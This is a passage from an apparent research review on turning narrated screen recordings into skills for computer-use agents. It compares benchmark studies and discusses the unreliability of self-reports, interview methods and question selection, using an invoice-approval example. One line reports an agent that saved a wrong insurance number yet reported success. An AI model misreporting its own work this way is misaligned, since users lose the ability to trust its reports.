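The model had a written statement of the goal instead of speech. The demonstrators worked from this text, the model read it before writing the skill, and the agent received it again before starting work. The researchers kept the text in every test where they withheld other evidence. So the experiment shows that recordings help an agent achieve a goal it already knows, which is useful, but it doesn't test whether an agent can infer what somebody wants.

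The changed chores have the same limitation. In one, the original task was to select a user's three largest investments by number of shares, and the new task was to select the two smallest. The new instruction stated this explicitly, and the prompt told the agent to give the user's instruction priority over the skill. If the bookkeeper's job were part of this test, the agent would receive an instruction such as "hold invoices from new suppliers", and the test would check whether it could find the Hold folder and move the right invoices there. A skill with the wrong rule, such as holding "large" invoices, might do no harm, because the instruction would take priority.

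OpenAI recommends its recorder for work that depends on the user's preferences, but says the recorder works best when the criteria for success are clear. Benchmark tasks tend to have clear criteria because a program has to grade the results, so they are a poor guide to how recordings convey preferences.

### Recorded steps against written ones

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) compared showing with telling more directly. It used 28 tasks in Windows programs, many of them old or specialized, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records. People who knew the software helped write the steps in one set of instructions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the steps in the other set, working for each task from a single screen recording of an expert doing it correctly. The goal, inputs and final checks for each task were the same in both sets.

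The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed correctly, without leaving unwanted changes behind.

| Agent | Expert-written steps | Steps from a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Each agent tried each task only once with each set of instructions, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the four agents that could complete a reasonable share of the tasks all did much better with the written steps. Opus 4.6 completed 22 tasks with them, compared with 14 without them.

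The steps from recordings mostly led to harmless failures. For five of the six agents, the share of runs that ended with a wrong result or an unwanted change was the same under both conditions, and for the sixth it was lower. These errors could still be serious. For example, one agent added a new patient to the dental records and reported success, but saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

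In the soybean study, rules learned from cases did better than the experts' own, but the program had hundreds of cases to learn from, while Gemini had one recording. That recording showed only the screen and highlighted clicks, with no keyboard log, so it could easily miss shortcuts and assumptions about the software. Narration could supply some of them. But the experts had time to write and check their instructions, while someone talking through a task may leave out as much as the surgeons did.

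### How to organize a recording

Even an accurate list of actions can be hard to follow. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, tested this with 85 Google Slides tasks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same recorded actions either as a numbered list or in groups with headings such as "Select title element". Fixed rules created the groups from clues such as a click in a new part of the screen, so the user didn't have to explain anything.

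Of the 85 tasks, 43 had vague descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional". Claude passed 33 of these without a demonstration, 37 with the plain list and 39 with the grouped actions. The improvement from no demonstration to grouped actions was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but Claude passed only two more tasks with grouped actions than with the plain list. On the 42 tasks with precise descriptions, no version of the demonstration helped.

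One vague task was to add contact information to a slide that had no box for body text. To create one, the demonstrator pressed a shortcut to open the menu search, typed "Text box", moved down and pressed Enter. Claude sometimes got these four steps wrong when they appeared in a plain list, where they look unrelated. It consistently succeeded when they were grouped under the heading "Open text box tool", which makes it clear that they form one operation.

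The heading describes what the keystrokes do, but not why the user wanted the text there, and the grading didn't test for that reason either. If the task was to make a title and subtitle consistent, any shared font size and weight would pass, whichever the user preferred. The agents also repeated the demonstrated task instead of doing a modified version. So the study is good evidence for having skill writers group steps and for reserving demonstrations for requests that don't specify the method, but it isn't evidence that headings capture the user's intent.

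### Adding knowledge after the recording

Some systems let users add what the recording lacks. In *OmegaUse-SOP*, Xiao, An and colleagues (2026) built one for engineers who simulate solar power plants. A model first describes each recorded step in words. The engineer then adds rules and marks which values change between projects.

Three models completed one, two and three of five simulation tasks without the system, and each completed all five with it. When the researchers gave the weakest model the raw recorded actions instead of descriptions, it completed only two. These figures count the best of three attempts, so they show what the agents could do on a good run rather than how often they would succeed.

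The engineer wrote two of the rules after watching the model fail. In one case, the model had clicked the wrong arrow beside a number, so the engineer added a rule that the down arrow decreases the value and the up arrow increases it. In the other, the model kept an old value when the user had asked for a new one, so the engineer told it to give the user's value priority. Hardly anyone would think to say these things while recording. Some of the remarks a skill needs depend on the agent's weaknesses, which even a perfectly self-aware expert can't know in advance.

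This method makes it hard to tell how well the skills would work on new tasks, because the engineer may have written rules for the same tasks the researchers later scored.

In *Alloy*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied what users do with a workflow that a model has inferred from their actions. Their browser extension draws the workflow as a diagram in which each box is a subtask with written instructions. Twelve people did three tasks, such as planning a weekend trip, using a different method for each task.

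| Method | Satisfied with the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Demonstrating the task, then editing the workflow | 9 of 12 |
| Writing a prompt for a single agent | 7 of 12 |
| Building the workflow by hand | 10 of 12 |

With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. Participants did find demonstrating less demanding than prompting on the two harder tasks. All 12 also adapted their recorded workflow to a similar task within two attempts by describing the change in words.

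Only 2 of the 12 participants noticed the diagram changing in front of them as they worked. Before running a workflow, participants fixed its structure, for example by letting two independent searches run at the same time. They tended to fix the instructions inside a box only after seeing a bad result, such as a trip with the wrong departure details. A Claude user who reads a draft skill before its first run is therefore looking for mistakes at the stage when these participants mostly corrected structure.

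Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system mainly captures how people do things and misses much of why they do them. They suggest that future versions record speech, gaze and gestures, and ask the user questions.

### Reasons that a model writes

Researchers can also have a model make up the reasons for recorded actions. He, Jin and Liu (2025) did this in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* to train an agent called PC Agent-E. Two people recorded 312 tasks in a day, without explaining their actions. For each action, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the task, the earlier steps, the screenshot and the action, and asked for the thought behind it.

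Claude is prompted to write in the first person, as if thinking just before the click. Red marks on the screenshot show where the person clicked, but Claude must not mention them, because the person never saw them. Claude therefore knows the person's choice and has to write a thought that leads up to it without revealing that knowledge. People in the choice blindness experiments were in a similar position when they explained choices they hadn't made.

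The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on the result. It completed 14.9 percent of 141 Windows tasks before training and 17.2 percent after training on the human actions with their reconstructed thoughts. When the training data also included nine alternative actions suggested by Claude for every step, each with its own reasoning, the model completed 36.0 percent, compared with 32.6 percent for Claude.

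So the large gain came from the alternatives, not from the thoughts behind the human clicks. He and colleagues didn't train a version on the human actions alone, so their results don't show whether those thoughts helped.

Invented thoughts can be useful, though, because training rewards a thought for leading to the right action, whoever had it. Suppose an agent sees a screen *s*, writes a thought *t*, and then takes an action *a*. Training raises

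P(*t* | *s*) × P(*a* | *s*, *t*)

which is the probability of writing that thought on that screen, times the probability of the recorded action given both. Nothing in this product depends on whether *t* ever passed through the person's mind. "I need to save this before closing it" is a good thought to learn before a click on Save, even if the person clicked out of habit and was thinking about lunch.

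For most clicks, the task and the screen determine the right action, so a plausible reason is good enough, but this isn't true of the bookkeeper's choices. If she puts a large invoice from a new supplier on hold, a model watching her could write "this amount needs review" or "I don't recognize this supplier". Either reason would explain the recorded click, but training on the wrong one would teach the agent the wrong rule.

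*UI-Mate* (2026) adds intent in the same way. A model labels each step of a recording with what was on the screen, the action, how the person could have found the target, and the intent. The intent label is a guess, though it may well be right. A skill writer working from a silent recording could also put such a guess into the skill file, where nobody could tell it apart from something the user had said.

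### Reports on the commercial tools

There don't seem to be any controlled tests of the commercial recorders. *Work2Skill* mentions both Record & Replay and Record a skill but tests neither. The evidence on commercial recorders comes from people trying them out, usually once.

The most useful account is by Lauren Eve Cantor in Verses Over Variables, although it predates Anthropic's feature. In May, she narrated a 13-minute screen recording of herself publishing an event, and a model turned it into a document that she later adapted into a skill. The document presented the exact prices of the event's three ticket types as standing policy. It also included an instruction to skip paid tickets for free events, although she had never shown the model a free event.

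So narration didn't stop the model from treating one case as a rule. But Cantor thought the best parts of the document were the list of information to gather before starting and the checklist for before publishing, and both came entirely from her narration. This fits the idea that speech is most useful for conveying conditions that never appear on the screen, though she had no version made without narration to compare it with.

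AI Business Insights' *Claude watches you work now* describes three tests by a YouTube creator who used Anthropic's recorder. He taught Claude to file expenses from receipts and said aloud that anything with "software" in its name or description belongs in the software category. Claude later had trouble with a receipt that had no total, a case he hadn't shown or mentioned. The other two tests, a weekly report and setting up a folder for a new client, went well, though he had demonstrated the folder setup in only about 30 seconds. This is a second-hand account of a few runs, so it can show that such failures happen but not how often.

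Davies, who has built more than 60 skills by hand, read through the more than 500 lines of the skill that drafts his newsletter and concluded that a recording of him writing would have captured almost none of them. One line forbids inventing personal details, a rule he added after a draft invented some. He doubts that he could have narrated this kind of judgment while writing. He didn't make a recording to check, and a newsletter depends on taste much more than an expense report does. But like the solar engineer's rules, many of his came from seeing a model get something wrong.

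### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have written skills from the same recordings with and without the narration, then compared those skills on changed tasks. *GUIDE* (2026) has the closest materials, screen recordings of people thinking aloud as they use complex software. It tests how well models understand what those users intend and what help they need during a session, which is a different ability from writing a skill that makes the right choice later.

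In a fairly simple experiment, people would record their own work while explaining it. A model would write two skills from each recording, one with access to the speech and one without, using the same images, logs and prompt for both. An agent would then try both skills on new cases, with only a general instruction such as "process this week's invoices", because a more specific instruction would reveal the rule.

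Two further conditions would make the result easier to interpret. In one, the model would first write its own reasons for the actions in the silent recording, to test whether the user's explanation helps more than the model's best guess. In the other, a separate group would record their work in silence, because deleting the speech from a narrated recording doesn't undo any effect that talking had on the work.

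The participants would also have to decide the new cases themselves, before seeing the agent's choices and without explaining their own. Researchers could then ask participants which of their decisions they stand by, in case their habits differ from what they want.

The choice of new cases matters most. Suppose that the user follows one of two rules, and each skill contains one of them. Let *r* be the chance that the narrated skill has the right rule, *g* the chance that the silent one does, and *d* the share of new cases where the two rules give different answers. Both skills get all the other cases right, so the average benefit of narration is

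*d* × (*r* − *g*)

With *r* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.5, narration makes the agent much more likely to learn the right rule. Its accuracy improves by 30 percentage points if every new invoice separates size from newness, but by only 1.5 points if 5 percent of them do. A test with 64 tasks would almost certainly miss the smaller improvement.

Explanations can also make a model's skills worse, as would happen if the model could guess the user's rule correctly 90 percent of the time but instead copied explanations that are right 80 percent of the time. An average over many users could hide this, because some users would name the right rule and others would lead the model to abandon a correct guess. The researchers would therefore need to report the two groups separately, using the participants' own decisions on the new cases to tell them apart.

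## Ways to check a narrator's account

Until someone runs that experiment, anyone who wants to rely on a recorded skill has to check the explanation behind it another way. The oldest way is to interview the narrator.

### Interviews about real incidents

In the 1980s, Gary Klein, who reported the case of the firefighter who credited extrasensory perception, helped develop the critical decision method, one of the best-known interview methods. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes how it works. The interviewer asks an expert for one real incident in which experience mattered, usually from the past three months. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions, and the interviewer turns it into a timeline. They then go back over the moments when the expert's view of the situation changed or a different action was possible.

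The questions vary from study to study. These are some that Klein's group used with fire commanders, with versions that would suit the bookkeeper:

| Subject of the question | In the firefighter studies | For the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | The color of the smoke | What on this invoice caught your eye? |
| Options | Whether to use a harness, a strap or a ladder belt in a rescue | What else could you have done with it? |
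| Similar cases | An earlier fire in which a billboard fell into the street | Did it remind you of another invoice? |
| Things that didn't happen | What might have followed if the commander had not acted | What might have gone wrong if you had paid it? |
| Novices' mistakes | What a less experienced officer might have done | What would a new clerk have done? |

The last two seem most useful for finding omissions. The bookkeeper may not remember checking the account number, but she can probably say that a new clerk would have paid the invoice without looking at the number. Klein and MacGregor found that asking what might have happened without an action brought out both the commander's expectations and his reasons.

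Other questions on Klein and MacGregor's list are riskier. One asks how the commander selected an option and what rule he was following, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect a plausible answer whether or not he had followed a rule. Klein and MacGregor find it understandable that experts who decide by recognition have trouble explaining the basis for their decisions. They used the detailed questions about deliberation mainly for basic research and thought applied studies could do without them. Someone checking a skill could also drop those questions and keep the ones about cues and comparisons, which are closer to the "how, never why" interviews that helped people notice switched photographs.

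Few studies have tested how accurate cognitive task analysis interviews are. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, found 73 studies that collected data through interviews, but only two that compared interviews with a gold standard for the procedure. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, surgeons left out about a third of the steps even after an interviewer prompted them.

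Interviewing several experts should help recover the steps that any one of them leaves out. If each surgeon had a 66 percent chance of mentioning any given step, independently of the others, two surgeons would cover 88 percent of the steps and three would cover 96 percent. In practice they will do worse, because a step that has become automatic for one surgeon has probably become automatic for the others. Chao and Salvendy still found in 1994 that adding experts, up to six, substantially increased the share of programmers' procedures that could be recovered.

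Pooling accounts is much less useful against misreports. If the firm's training manual tells staff to review large invoices, three bookkeepers may all give size as their reason while reacting to unfamiliar names, so their agreement would be evidence only that they had read the same manual. Pooling is also impossible for many office tasks because there is only one bookkeeper to ask.

It's also unclear how much better an interview is than thinking aloud. Chao's *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge* compared four methods with 24 people. The methods included interviews, think-aloud protocols and induction, in which a program derives rules from examples. For finding faults in programs, interviews and induction produced better knowledge than thinking aloud. For diagnosis and interpretation, the methods didn't differ significantly, though a study this small could easily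 have missed a real difference. Induction also took less time than interviewing.

The usual objection to cognitive task analysis is that it takes too much time. Riggle, Wadman and colleagues (2013), in *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, adapted a shorter version for teaching medical procedures. An interviewer films a doctor responding to a set problem, then goes through the video with the doctor, one action at a time. A model that has just received a screen recording could do much the same with its user. It would have to do this before the company discards the video, which in Anthropic's case means before or soon after the draft appears.

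### Asking about the right invoice

A user who records a ten-minute task won't sit through an hour of questions, so it matters which ones the model asks. Suppose the bookkeeper's remark has a reliability of 0.6, which leaves the size rule at 0.6 and the newness rule at 0.4. She still slips 5 percent of the time. The expected information from asking her about an invoice is

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | rule)

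Here *H* is entropy, measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term measures the learner's uncertainty about her answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the learner were given her rule.

She would hold the 900-dollar invoice from a new supplier with probability 0.05 under the size rule and 0.95 under the newness rule, so the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41, and the entropy is 0.98 bits. Slips account for 0.29 bits, which would remain even if we knew her rule. The other 0.69 bits come from not knowing which rule she uses.

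| Invoice | Would hold it, size rule | Would hold it, newness rule | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900, new supplier | 5% | 95% | 0.69 bits |
| $8,000, old supplier | 95% | 5% | 0.69 bits |
| $7,000, new supplier | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| $400, old supplier | 5% | 5% | 0 bits |

The learner starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the rule, and one well-chosen question is expected to remove about 70 percent of it. If the narrator says she would pay the 900-dollar invoice, the probability of the size rule rises to 0.97, and if she says she would hold it, the probability falls to 0.07. Asking about more large invoices from new suppliers would not reduce the uncertainty, no matter how many the learner asks about.

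One question is not enough if she might be combining the rules. Someone who holds an invoice when either condition is true would give the same answer about the 900-dollar invoice as someone who cares only about newness. Asking about the 8,000-dollar invoice as well separates all four possibilities (size alone, newness alone, both required, either sufficient), because each would produce a different pair of answers.

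Researchers in active reward learning, where a robot chooses its own questions about what a person wants, use the same formula. Bıyık and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the formula also tends to make the robot ask questions people can answer easily, because the second term counts against questions that would leave the person unsure too.

Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot uses a similar calculation. Once the robot is uncertain enough to interrupt, it works out how each possible answer to each candidate question would change its beliefs about the dish, then picks the question with the largest expected drop in entropy. If it can't tell whether the person is making oatmeal or a parfait, "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" is a good choice.

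They simplify the calculation by treating every answer as equally likely. In the invoice example, this hardly matters at a reliability of 0.6, where the question about the 900-dollar invoice would score 0.68 bits instead of the correct 0.69. If the learner gives her remark a reliability of 0.95, however, it predicts that she will pay the invoice, and only the unlikely answer would overturn its belief. The correct value of the question is then 0.17 bits, but the simplified calculation gives −0.23 because it assigns the unlikely answer a probability of one half. The useless question about another large invoice from a new supplier scores zero, so it would rank higher. A learner that treats its user's remarks as highly reliable could therefore pass over the question most likely to correct it.

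A more basic problem is that her answer is another self-report. If she sincerely believes that she holds large invoices, she may answer from that belief and say she would pay an imaginary small one. If someone who follows the newness rule but has just said "large" answers from the stated rule half the time, the question provides 0.21 bits of information instead of 0.69. If such a person always answers from the stated rule, the question provides none.

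It would therefore be better to show her a real invoice, preferably among several others and without asking for a reason. The learner would then see her decision instead of her prediction of it.

### Why this one and not that one

A narrator can answer "Why did you hold this invoice?" with any reason that sounds sensible, but "Why did you hold this one and pay that one?" calls for a difference between the two. Philosophers call an answer to the second kind of question a contrastive explanation.

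This check depends on the choice of the second invoice. In the original recording, every invoice the bookkeeper held was larger and from a newer supplier than every invoice she paid, so she could still answer "because it's large" to any comparison between them. If she has held an 8,000-dollar invoice from a new supplier and paid an 8,000-dollar invoice from an old one, size, the reason she already gave, can't explain the difference. She might still invent another reason, such as a badly formatted address.

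Hwang and colleagues compared a demonstration with the shortest path, an approach they took from 2024 work by Peng and colleagues on similar contrasts. Peng and colleagues told a language model that a person had behaved differently in two situations and asked it which hidden preference would explain the change. When the model was uncertain, it could query the person. When the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* is uncertain, it requests more demonstrations instead.

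These systems ask questions when something is missing or vague. To catch misreports, a learner would also have to ask questions when the explanation is clear. After "I skip these because they are large", it could reply that all three suppliers were also new, and ask to see how she handles a large invoice from a familiar one. No published system seems to do this with narrated computer work, though it doesn't look technically difficult as long as the model can find out which suppliers are new.

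### Checking words against actions

A model can run some checks without asking the user anything. It can look for recorded actions that contradict each stated rule. If the bookkeeper says she holds large invoices but pays one for 9,000 dollars in the same recording, either her rule has an exception or it's wrong. The model can also look for anything the held invoices have in common that she didn't mention.

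A contradiction may never turn up in ten minutes of routine work. The firm's records are a better place to look. They show which invoices the bookkeeper held over the past year, when she wasn't explaining herself, so neither reactivity nor a wish to be consistent with her own words could have affected those decisions. If she slips 5 percent of the time, each past invoice for which the rules give different answers shifts the odds between them by a factor of 19. A few dozen old invoices could settle which rule she follows, unless the policy changed partway through the year or someone else was covering for her.

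If the records contain no such cases, she can demonstrate them. Anthropic's recorder can update a skill from a second recording, so she could spend two minutes recording herself handling a small invoice from a new supplier and a large one from an old supplier. The CoinRun experiments suggest this could work, since a few levels that separated the two goals helped the agents a lot.

Users may not think of these cases on their own, just as most teachers in the collecting game did not. Klein and MacGregor address this by asking experts about their own errors and about incidents where a less experienced person might have failed. Before the user finishes, a recorder could prompt them to describe the last time the task went wrong or needed special treatment.

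### Trial runs

Another option is to let the agent try the skill on changed inputs and see what it does. In an example from Li and colleagues, a shopper using their browser extension, *Alloy*, demonstrates how she compares phones, then runs the resulting workflow to check that it behaves as she intended.

But an ordinary batch of invoices may be a weak test. If the size rule and the newness rule disagree on 5 percent of invoices, there is a 36 percent chance that a trial on 20 random invoices will include none of them. It takes 59 invoices to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Deliberately choosing one invoice on which the rules disagree provides the needed case with much less work.

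As in the proposed experiment, the bookkeeper should decide what to do with each test invoice before she sees the agent's choices. The agent shouldn't be able to send money during the trial.

Trial runs can reveal failures that have nothing to do with self-knowledge, such as clicking the wrong arrow or keeping an old value. But users who see that something has gone wrong don't always know what to change. In the soccer study, one round of feedback made programs more complete but not reliably more correct.

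### Reading the draft skill

The bookkeeper may well object if the draft contains a 5,000-dollar cut-off that she never mentioned, but she may not notice her own misreport. No study appears to have tested this directly, though choice blindness research suggests that people often miss such errors. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and secretly reversed the meaning of some of their answers. When participants then discussed the survey, 69 percent failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said. This task resembles reviewing a skill more than choosing between faces does, because participants were reading written statements of their own views.

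In one respect, the bookkeeper has a harder task than the people in that experiment, who could have noticed a mismatch between the page and the answers they remembered giving. A draft that repeats her misreport matches her memory, so she would find nothing to correct however carefully she read it. If she would approve the size rule equally often whether it was true or false, her approval is no evidence that the rule is true.

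This inference could be too pessimistic. She has more at stake than a survey participant, she can take her time, and seeing "large invoices" written down as a general rule may remind her of the landlord's invoice, which she pays every month. Grassi and colleagues also found that people notice more than they mention. A study could measure the effect fairly easily by having people follow a rule they can't accurately describe, then showing them drafts with and without the error.

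A few changes would probably make the review more useful. The draft could mark whether each sentence comes from the user's speech, the screen or the model's guess. It could list features she didn't mention, such as the supplier's history, so that she can say whether each one matters. Morris and colleagues' participants gave their fairly accurate reports in response to this kind of list. The draft could also show what the skill would do with the 900-dollar invoice, so that she reviews a decision as well as the text.

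A colleague might be a better reviewer than the person who made the recording, at least for catching omissions. A colleague who has dealt with a fraudulent supplier will notice that the skill doesn't check bank details. But a colleague is less likely to spot a misreport, because most outsiders would have guessed "she holds the large ones" themselves.

### When words and actions conflict

If these checks turn up a real conflict between what the narrator says and what she does, somebody has to decide which the skill should follow. For example, the bookkeeper may say she holds large invoices, when for the past year she has held small invoices from new suppliers and paid large ones from old suppliers.

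There is a good case for following her actions, because a year of consistent decisions can't be a slip the way a single exception could. She may have had trouble with new suppliers and become wary of them without forming a rule about it, much as the firefighter left a dangerous room without being able to explain why. The soybean program also did better with cases pathologists had diagnosed than with rules they had stated. An agent that follows one sentence of hers over her pattern of behavior may miss her most valuable knowledge.

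But people can also behave consistently in ways they would be ashamed of. The invoices she holds might come mostly from suppliers with foreign-sounding names, a pattern she has never noticed and would be upset to learn about. An agent that copied her behavior would apply the same prejudice to every invoice, possibly across a whole company, and the reason might never appear in writing. She at least endorses her stated rule about size, and her manager or an auditor can read it and object. Less sinister habits, such as checking the first invoices of the day more carefully than the last, raise the same problem.

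The psychologist Fiery Cushman gives a more surprising argument for taking stated reasons seriously in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). In rationalization, as he uses the term, a person acts, then comes up with beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and often adopts them. Cushman argues that the resulting explanation is useful even though it misstates what caused the action.

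Cushman starts from the idea that habits, instincts and social norms guide behavior alongside deliberate reasoning. They often contain good information, because they come from past experience, evolution or other people, but people can't access it directly when they reason. They can, however, look at what they did and ask what they would have to believe and want for it to make sense. The answer puts some of that information in a form they can use to plan. Cushman compares this to inverse reinforcement learning that people apply to their own behavior.

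On this view, the bookkeeper's explanation could be wrong about why she acted and still improve her future decisions. If habit makes her pause when she sees an unfamiliar supplier, and she concludes that new suppliers are risky, she has learned something true, even if she never had that thought while working.

The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning also reveals a weakness in this use of the argument. Someone inferring their own motives faces the same ambiguity as any other learner, so if the bookkeeper infers her reasons from the three invoices, she could easily settle on size and draw a useless rule from a useful habit. Rationalization is more likely to extract the right information when the behavior is varied, which is another reason to show her cases where the possible rules give different answers before asking her to explain herself.

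In a response published with Cushman's article, the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that much rationalization instead serves to protect people's view of themselves as competent, moral and consistent. It may help them stay motivated, but it doesn't aim at the truth. If he is right, misreports will tend to flatter the speaker. A bookkeeper will more readily find a reason that makes her look careful than one that makes her look nervous or biased, so a learner should give less weight to flattering reasons.

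The choice blindness researchers Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall welcomed Cushman's attempt to explain rationalization but thought he had neglected its social side. People often produce reasons because somebody else wants to hear them. Users who narrate a demonstration do this too, since a company has asked them to explain each choice to a listener. A reason may satisfy the listener and end the conversation even if the speaker would not use it to plan anything.

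The learner can resolve part of the dispute by separating what caused the bookkeeper to hold those invoices from what she wants the agent to do from now on. She has no special authority on the first question, since a year of records may be better evidence than her memory. Her answer to the second carries far more weight, though her employer may overrule her.

When a narrator's actions conflict with what she said, the agent could show her both and ask for a decision rather than an explanation: "You said you hold large invoices. You have also held 14 small ones from new suppliers. Should I hold those too?" She can answer without working out why she held them. The question is leading, which is a serious fault when the aim is to find out what she was thinking. It is a smaller fault here because she is deciding what to do in future, but the agent should still show her the invoices so that she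 isn't just agreeing with its summary.

While it waits for an answer, the agent must decide whether to pay or hold the next 900-dollar invoice from a new supplier. That depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the agent is 60 percent sure of the size rule, it should hold the invoice whenever a wrong payment would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a needless delay. At 95 percent, the wrong payment would have to do more than 19 times as much harm. Even then, holding may be better if paying could send 900 dollars to a fraudster and the alternative is a phone call.
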